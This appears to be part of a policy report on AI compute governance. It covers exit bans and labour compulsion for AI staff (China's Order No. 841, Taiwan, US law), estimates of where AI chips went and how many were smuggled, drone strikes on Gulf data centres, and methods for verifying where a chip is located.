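Stopping people from leaving is harder to justify. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) sets out the test that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, applies to limits on this right. A limit must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others.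 It must also be proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its aim. The committee stated in 1999 that a state fails this test if it stops someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 does not formally bind it.

South Korea relies mainly on contracts with state backing. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries such as semiconductors and batteries, a company with a strategic technology can ask the industry ministry to designate key employees as specialists, if they consent. Their contracts can then restrict moves to foreign competitors. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the ministry for records of their travel in and out of the country, but it can't stop them from leaving.

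Taiwan has a true exit control, but only for travel to mainland China. People who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level need approval to go there, and this requirement can continue for three years after they leave the job. Those who go without approval face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. The rule does not cover people whose work is entirely privately funded. The first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip making at 14 nanometres and below.

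### China's Order No. 841

China can impose much broader bans. State Council Order No. 841, which regulates leaving and entering the country, took effect on 15 September 2026. Its aims include protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 allows Chinese citizens to be barred from leaving on three grounds. The table is based on the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

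| What the citizen has done | Who can impose the ban | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Committed illegal or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or, after checks by diplomatic missions or other bodies, the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
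| Broken export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or other State Council departments | No limit stated |

AI staff have most reason to worry about the last ground, which requires only a breach and a possible danger, not a court ruling or actual harm. The order sets no maximum length for such a ban, and National Law Review found no implementing rules that set one. Officials may have to renew these bans from time to time. In Shandong province, the High People's Court's 2019 notice to courts, *关于调整限制出境相关工作的补充通知*, generally caps each border-control entry at three months, or a year for suspects in major national-security cases. It is unknown whether any similar cap applies to bans under Order No. 841.

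Article 6 requires the deciding authority to tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. The authority may withhold this information where disclosure could affect national security, a criminal investigation "or similar matters". That exception could cover most technology cases, because officials can easily describe a danger to technological security as a national security matter. Immigration officers at the border pass on only what the authority's notice contains. Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*, which draws on interviews by BBC Chinese, reports that citizens cannot check whether they are under a ban. Unless officials tell them, they generally find out when they apply for documents or try to leave.

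Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read Article 4 narrowly. They conclude that officials may keep someone in the country only if there is both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to industrial or technological security, so the person's occupation or employer is not enough on its own. They also believe that written notice must come before an exit ban takes effect, but Article 6 sets no such deadline.

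The government defends the order on similar grounds. The National Immigration Administration told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the order would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). In the same article, an unnamed professor at a police university said that Article 4 applies only when both conditions are met. Other official descriptions are less reassuring. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) lists tighter controls on "certain departures and arrivals" among the order's purposes. Capital FM reports that a government platform for refuting rumours called the rules a preventative measure against, among others, "individuals with unusual travel patterns", a category that does not require any breach.

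Human Rights Watch objects that the order's terms are too vague to meet the UN test and that withholding notice denies people due process. In an earlier criticism of Chinese passport limits, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that a government invoking national security must specify how a person's departure would threaten it. Article 4 does not require officials to be that specific.

The two conditions in Article 4 do limit officials, but they protect people less than they seem to. The State Council issued the order under the 2013 Exit and Entry Administration Law. Article 12(5) of that law already lets authorities bar citizens who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving, so officials who could not prove a breach could use that article instead. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reports that the rights group Safeguard Defenders had counted 15 Chinese laws allowing exit bans. In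 March 2026, six months before the order took effect, authorities barred the co-founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country.

The order therefore probably adds less new power than the headlines suggested. It mainly provides a clearer legal basis for existing controls, as CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese research centre on export controls, points out. Shen Yu-chung of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council criticised the rules on the same grounds, saying in The Standard's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* that they "legalise" border controls that previously had no legal foundation. He was especially concerned about Taiwanese technology workers, because Beijing regards people from Taiwan as Chinese citizens.

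The order's effect on other foreigners is less clear. Human Rights Watch says Article 5 lets authorities stop foreigners on China's sanctions lists from leaving, but the article's text covers only refusing them visas or entry. The risk to foreigners already in China comes from Article 28 of the 2013 law, which bars them from leaving if they are criminal suspects or defendants, or if other laws or regulations forbid their departure. CISTEC thinks authorities could apply Article 28 to a foreigner who breaks export-control rules.

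Global Times also compared the order with Australian and American passport laws. Australia can refuse or cancel a passport on reasonable suspicion that the holder would prejudice security, and the US State Department can refuse one if the applicant's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The comparison is partly fair, since American citizens generally need a passport to leave the country. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of a passport belonging to a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. But the State Department must give specific reasons in writing, and its power depends on what a person does abroad, so it would be hard to stop a researcher from taking a job in Paris.

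### China's limits on sending staff abroad

While Order No. 841 restricts individuals, State Council Order No. 837, on outbound investment, restricts the companies that send them abroad. It took effect on 1 July 2026, and Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) translates its main articles. Article 13 bars investors from moving export-banned technology to another country by sending technical staff there, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. If the technology's export is only restricted, investors may use these methods with permission.

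A Shanghai AI company that opens a subsidiary in Singapore can send an accountant there, or an engineer who will work only with published software. It needs permission to send an engineer to teach the new team a method on the restricted list, and it can't send one to teach a method on the prohibited list. Whether the company can send someone depends on the content of the work they will do.

Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) says the article closes a perceived gap by making explicit that export limits cover staff transfers and training as well as formal licences and sales of intellectual property. The law firm expects the article to affect "offshore washing", in which technology companies with Chinese roots move people and assets abroad to raise foreign capital or prepare for a sale.

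Order No. 837 applies to investors, a term that includes companies, other organisations and individuals resident in China. An engineer who resigns and joins a Singaporean company is probably not an investor, but she could still break the Export Control Law by sharing what she knows, and so face a ban under Article 4. 陈, 段 and 解 (2026) connect the two orders in this way in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* and advise companies to add staff travel to their export-control checks. Companies that follow this advice will screen many trips that the state never examines. Song and Guan recommend a legal review whenever a core team relocates, an employee leaves for an overseas competitor, or a change of ownership would take technology abroad.

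### Why ordering people to work is harder

Article 8 of the ICCPR forbids forced or compulsory labour, with exceptions for work by prisoners, military service, emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community, and normal civic duties. A shortage of security engineers at a new cluster would fit none of these exceptions. A government might invoke the emergency exception during a cyberattack that was shutting down hospitals, but it would struggle to justify keeping people at their posts once the attack was over. China accepted similar limits in 2022 by ratifying another treaty, the International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention.

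The difference between requiring companies to supply something and requiring people to take particular jobs is clearest in American law. The Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers Congress must renew periodically, lets the President require companies to accept national defence contracts and perform them ahead of other business, but it excludes "contracts of employment".

Suppose the President wants a cloud company to provide 50,000 chips and ten security engineers to protect a government model. He can order the company to supply the chips, even if other customers have to wait. He can also order it to provide security as a service, and the company will probably assign ten of its engineers. But any of them can resign the next morning. The company still owes the service and has to find a replacement, which may be impossible if only a few dozen people have the skill.

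Congress could remove the exception from the Act, but the Thirteenth Amendment would still ban slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. A statute that threatened engineers with prison for quitting their jobs at a cluster would look similar.

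The Supreme Court has allowed some compelled service. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), it upheld a Florida law that made men work on local roads for six days a year, and in 1918 it upheld the military draft. Congress also authorised a draft specifically for doctors in 1950. Courts might therefore uphold a draft of AI security engineers if it brought them into the armed forces, but such a draft would need a new act of Congress and probably a war or something close to one.

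Other countries have gone further in wartime. From May 1940 the British labour minister could direct anyone in the country to perform any service he specified. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 obliges most adults of working age to perform defence service once the state declares a mobilisation. Powers like these can put an engineer at a particular site, but they can't ensure good work. A supervisor can't easily tell whether an alignment researcher who works her full hours is withholding her best ideas.

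| Power | Where it exists | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a task | United States, through the deemed-export rule and the October 2022 limits on US persons; China, through the Export Control Law and Order No. 837 | Do other work, for the same employer or another |
| Forbid entering | Nearly every state, over foreigners | Work at home or in a third country |
| Forbid leaving | China, through Order No. 841 and the 2013 law; Taiwan, for trips to mainland China; the United States, in narrow cases, by refusing a passport | Resign or change jobs inside the country |
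| Order a task | United States, over companies, through the Defense Production Act | Resign, because the Act excludes employment contracts |
| Order a place | Employers, through contracts; states, over conscripts and, in wartime, some civilians | Resign from an ordinary job; a conscript has no such right |

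## Where clusters were built and where controlled chips went

No government publishes a full count of AI chips and their locations, so researchers estimate both, mainly from five kinds of incomplete records.

| Record | How researchers use it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster censuses | Collect public reports about individual clusters | Clusters whose owners stay quiet, especially in China |
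| Satellite images | Estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its chips from its power | Who uses the chips, and sites nobody has spotted |
| Company filings | Convert chip designers' revenue into numbers of chips | The country where the buyer installs them |
| Customs records | Follow declared shipments of chips and servers between countries | Undeclared shipments |
| Enforcement records | Add up the chips in indictments, plea deals and press investigations | Diversion that nobody has detected |

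Company filings are a good starting point because a few companies design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Delivered chips may wait for installation, so sales figures can include chips that are not yet running in clusters.

### Shares of computing power by country

The best current figures by country come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which combines customs records with data on domestic chip production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have received about 18%.

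The American share of new computing power was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to yearly estimates by Epoch AI reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was at most about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

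Chinese companies hold a small share of the fast-growing total of AI computing power, but their holdings still rose from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Those figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

An older census gives a similar share for the United States but a higher one for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogued individual clusters instead of shipments. Using such data, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used the same kind of data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified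 systems. The census counts clusters in operation and the customs method counts deliveries, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not mean that China's share fell.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, or 45% of the world total, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Trade, summarised in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The US share of AI computing power is much larger because many data centres hold ordinary servers, which are of little use for training frontier models.

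### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues found 775 data centre projects outside the United States by asking an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, then checking the results by hand. The projects represent $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The question's wording probably skewed the results towards projects that governments had publicised, and some planned projects may never open.

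| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Most of the Chinese investment is in China, and projects that Chinese companies run elsewhere account for only 1% of the total. Excluding projects with unknown operators, American companies run projects that account for about 75% of the investment. Every AI project whose processors the researchers could identify used American designs.

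When the operator is foreign, two governments can claim authority over the same machines. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Norland, and the US government orders it to stop a customer's training run while Norland's regulator orders it to continue. Norland can seize the building, but the US government can punish the parent company and refuse it chips. Which order the company obeys will depend on which threat it fears more, so a host that wants real control needs either a domestic operator or an agreement with the operator's home government. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate such claims with the host too.

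One estimate is that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. This includes the 54% that the market research firm Synergy Research Group places on American soil, plus the 48% of the remaining 46% that American companies operate. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI chips give a similar total of about 81%. The United States has 72% of the chips, China has 10%, which are out of US reach, and American companies operate 48% of the other 18%. The US government does not necessarily control the capacity counted in either total.

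### How much placement rules can explain

The AI Diffusion Rule, the strictest placement rule, did not create the American lead. The American share was already about 60% in 2022, more than two years before BIS issued the rule, and it kept rising after BIS dropped the rule. Companies may have changed some plans between January and May 2025, when they still expected to comply, but those few months could hardly account for a lead this large.

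The controls on chip sales to China are a more plausible cause, because they have applied since October 2022. They probably explain part of China's low share, but much less of the American share. If China had received twice as much computing power, and every other country had given up chips in proportion, the American share would have fallen from 72% to 64%. With three times as much for China, it would still have been 56%.

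Capital explains more of where clusters were built. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The American companies also build abroad, but their land, power contracts and construction teams are mostly in the United States.

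AI companies cannot get as many chips as they want, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington research institute. A company with too few chips has good reason to install them at whichever site is ready first. For most American companies, that site is likely to be in the United States, whether or not a rule requires it.

Electricity matters too, but it is not enough. China generates more than any other country and has added capacity quickly, yet it has a small share of the computing power because it lacks chips. For countries that can buy chips freely, electricity and permits are more often the obstacle. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied overall, but for 27% in Ireland and 25% in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were a recurring problem. The rate was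 30% in Malaysia, which has still built a great deal.

Land seems to matter least. The Gulf states had plenty of land, state money, cheap energy and easy permits, but still drew only a small part of the world's AI hardware. American chip licensing held them back for some time, so the Gulf is one region where placement rules may have made a large difference.

American trade policy also favours domestic sites. In January 2026 President Trump exempted certain advanced chips from a 25% tariff if they were going to American data centres, according to UA.News' *US goods imports hit record $365.3 billion in October*. The exemption mostly removed a disadvantage that the government had created, since the tariff would have made it more expensive to build in Texas than in a country that charges no such duty.

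Placement rules probably reduced China's share and delayed building in the Gulf, but the American lead over Europe and most of Asia has more to do with who had the money. Nobody has reliably measured how much each cause contributed, because the data begin in 2022, the same year as the main controls on China, which leaves almost no earlier period for comparison.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have evaded the controls on chip sales to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would provide most of it.

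Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first began with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had probably found about 25% of the diverted chips, but possibly as few as 10% or as many as 80%. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If 100,000 diverted chips were known, the true number would be 400,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1 million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling.

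The second method multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Its central estimate was 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. Epoch AI then averaged the two, which produced a narrower range than either method alone. Part of that narrowing comes from the averaging, not from better evidence.

Two other groups have published estimates. The table gives them all in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI compares them.

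| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap between the estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its count of sellers. If CNAS misjudged the size of the grey market, the other two probably did as well.

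Court cases offer firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. In the largest, American prosecutors indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of hardware allegedly bound for China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of it arrived. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* warns that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data, so the small number of proven cases is weak evidence of the total.

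According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion, but records of lawful trade also differ when customs offices classify goods differently or list different countries of origin. Because Chinese customs recorded these servers, China's 10% share may already include some smuggled chips.

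Legal sales may soon supply China with more controlled chips than smuggling does. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia H200s and comparable AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional documents in Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures*. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so if all the approved chips had arrived, they would have exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling over the previous two years. Far fewer may have arrived, because Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

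### The Megaspeed case

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for, most of them recent models, would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They could be in China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none reached China.

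The US Commerce Department opened an export-control inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence* reports that Singapore's police began their own investigation in October 2025. Singapore officials have complained that they received little help from Washington. American prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December 2026.

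CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reports that lawmakers and state governments are now also asking whether Nvidia, Megaspeed's supplier, evaded export rules itself. The case shows how hard it is to trace chips after a sale. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites, but two years after the first inquiry began, the public still does not know where about 50,000 processors are.

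### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American law generally allowed these rentals, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose, until the remote-access rule of November 2026 restricted them.

Malaysia has the best-known rental market. On the ChinaTalk programme in January 2025, Dylan Patel described three gigawatts of capacity there, about as much as Meta had worldwide a year earlier. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, described two neighbouring data centres near the Singapore border on the same programme. The Malaysian company YTL Power was building one for a large Nvidia cluster, and the Chinese operator GDS was running the other. Goodrich considered the arrangement a warning sign, but the data centres' proximity is not evidence of a breach.

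Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent. Their rentals outside the United States and China are limited, because other countries have together received only about 18% of the world's supply, and their own companies use much of that. Even a quarter of that 18% would be 4.5% of the world total, nearly one and a half times what China has at home. Chinese companies have also rented from American cloud providers, whose chips may be in the United States and so not counted in the 18%.

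Individual cases are hard to confirm. Heffernan reports an accusation that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained partly on restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusation entirely unfounded. Only the data centre's customer records could settle such a dispute, and the company that holds them may have reasons to keep them private.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

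A data centre's location also determines whether an enemy can hit it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated with drone strikes on targets that included American data centres. The strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a facility in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). On 1 March a fire broke out in the UAE, the authorities cut power to a group of buildings, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. SunStar's *Amazon cloud hubs in UAE damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that about a dozen core Amazon services failed, affecting customers that included financial institutions.

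Amazon first expected repairs to take at least a day. On 15 September, more than six months later, it announced that it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centres kept separate from others so that one accident does not disable them all. In its statement in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, the company said it was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain region, which cruise missiles also hit months after the first strikes, was effectively offline.

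Most customers resumed work elsewhere because they had backups or could copy data that was still accessible. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that the UAE, which generally has strict rules about keeping data in the country, let some organisations move theirs abroad. The government had to relax its rules because keeping everything in one place had become dangerous.

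The strikes damaged cloud facilities, not frontier training clusters, so they do not show directly what would happen to a cluster. The losses could be larger, because AI data centres are usually bigger and easier to hit, and each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion. At that rate, the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, about 200 miles from Iran, would cost at least $250 billion. A developer could resume an interrupted training run on other chips if it had saved a copy of the weights elsewhere, but each extra copy gives thieves another target. A rule that confined the weights to one site for secrecy would make a single strike much more damaging.

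The strikes may also have changed where companies want to build. By September OpenAI had not signed a lease for its expected 20% of the Abu Dhabi campus, more than a year after officials announced its participation. Wall Street Journal reporting carried in the Hindustan Times links the delay to the war, but OpenAI has not given a reason. Emirati officials have discussed underground data centres and drone defences. Underground sites would cost more and be harder for satellites to observe, although their cooling equipment would still have to release heat somewhere.

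### Who uses the hardware, and what would have happened without the rules

These records show fairly well which countries have the most AI hardware, and they sometimes show who owns it. They show much less about who uses it. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI notes, so a list of owners includes many cloud companies and few of their customers. Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of use, but it calls its figures for frontier developers more tentative than its standard data.

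A country's chip total is also a poor measure of how much frontier training happens there. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, and frontier developers used less than half of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest were used for other work, such as running smaller models for businesses. A country could have many chips but no frontier training, or it could host frontier training with a modest total concentrated in one very large cluster.

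The records also cannot show what companies would have built without a rule, but the November 2026 rule may allow a useful comparison. Its general licence requirement covers Malaysia and four other countries but leaves out many of their neighbours. Over the next year, researchers can use customs data to see whether shipments fall in the five countries and rise in the neighbouring ones. The comparison will be imperfect, because BIS chose the five for their high risk of diversion and exempted American-owned recipients. If shipments to Vietnam jumped as those to Malaysia fell, displacement would be the most likely explanation, but researchers would still need customer records to tell whether the same companies were using the chips.

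## Technical tests of chip location and of training across several sites

Customs records and court cases show only roughly where chips went. Engineers can test more directly whether a chip is where its owner claims, and whether a frontier model still has to be trained at a single site. A company can ignore a placement rule if nobody can check where its chips are, and a limit on the size of any one site achieves little if training works just as well across twenty small ones.

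### How a delay limits distance

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret key, with which it can sign messages to prove its identity. To check where a chip is, a server at a known place sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia. If the chip's signed reply arrives 6 milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in empty space, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 900 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not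 in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit in fibre is 3,000 kilometres, and the chip could be in Malaysia or southern China.

A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign all add delay. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. With several servers, the chip must lie in the area that is within the maximum distance of every server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which estimates the chip's most likely location by comparing the delays with past measurements. It warns that network methods are not enough on their own.

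A rule that keeps chips out of China requires only a rough location, but a rule that names a province requires a much more precise one. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), timing is typically very imprecise, but can be precise if the server is very close to the chip. Confirming that a chip is within 50 kilometres of a server requires the signal's whole round trip to take no more than half a millisecond, so the government would need a server in or near every permitted area.

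### Published tests and Nvidia's software

Few tests with measured errors are public. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that timed replies from a rented machine and checked the results against 11 false data centre locations around the world. The timings ruled out nine of the 11 and were consistent with the true site. One of the 169 measuring points that responded gave a physically impossible reading because its operator had registered the wrong location for it, and the method discarded it. The test shows that timing can rule out most distant false locations for one site, but two still passed, so a regulator would need more servers or another kind of evidence.

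*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100. It cites estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a worldwide network of servers. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage.

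Nvidia's own location software, Fleet Intelligence, is a program that customers install on their servers to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Reuters found in December 2025 that the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers was enough to estimate which country the chip was in. The software cannot switch a chip off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted its value against smuggling because it was voluntary at first, and an operator hiding smuggled chips could decline to install it.

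Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in early November 2026 the company began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud providers that want to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the number of processors covered at more than 100,000. Even if each equalled 2.5 H100s, they would make up only a little over 1% of the world's AI computing power.

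The software works with three generations of chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, have built-in cryptographic proof of identity. For the older H100 and H200, the software relies on ordinary readings from the server. Nvidia has not announced a start date for the new requirement or penalties for customers that refuse, and it has not explained how it will verify locations during government audits.

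Location checks have three weaknesses. Network delay makes the result imprecise. A determined owner may tamper with the chip, the software or the measurements. Chips that buyers already own may never receive the necessary update, which matters a great deal in China, where smuggled chips may already provide about a third of the country's AI computing power.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require exporters to secure advanced AI chips against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, and senators added a companion version to their annual defence bill (Mondaq, 2026).

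Chip companies might be able to satisfy the Chip Security Act with stocktaking and no timing checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes a definition from the committee's text under which "periodic on-site audits or inventories" also count as a security mechanism. That is looser than the mandate for location verification described in a congressional press release, which is summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year to require it. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the department could also waive parts of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

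The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's own product already estimates which country a chip is in, so the association's claim is hard to believe for customers who cooperate, though "untested" is still fair for those who don't.

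Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. The committee's text applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips that are already in Chinese data centres and stay there.

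### How on-site inspection compares

Inspectors can also visit a site, pick a random sample of chips, compare the serial numbers with export records and check that the machines are running. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a tenth of a site's chips had disappeared, a random sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time.

The sample is reliable only if the list it is drawn from is complete and accurate. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in autumn 2026 that the company had counted all its chips at Megaspeed's sites. His statement does not explain Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 uncatalogued processors. Inspectors can also be deceived. American prosecutors allege that defendants in the Supermicro case showed inspectors non-working replica servers in place of machines they had already sent to China.

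Avellar and Grunewald compare inspection with cheaper methods, including requests to send a particular chip to an American embassy or trade office within a day or two.

| Method | Cost and burden | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Highest, because trained staff must travel to each site and get inside | That sampled chips are in the building and working that day |
| Live video inspection | Lower, though some versions need fixed cameras | The same, with less certainty, because video can be faked |
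| Random return request | Shipping and a missing chip for the owner; secure storage and trained staff for the embassy | That a chip was probably in the right country when the request arrived |
| Signed timing check | Up to $12.5 million a year for the server network | That a working chip is within some distance of a server, as often as the inspector likes |

They rate all of these highly effective except video, which they rate medium. Nobody yet uses return requests or timing checks to enforce export controls, so those two ratings are forecasts. They also recommend running timing checks continuously and sending inspectors where the results look wrong. BIS has too few staff to make inspections the routine check.

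### Why training needs constant exchange, and how to reduce it

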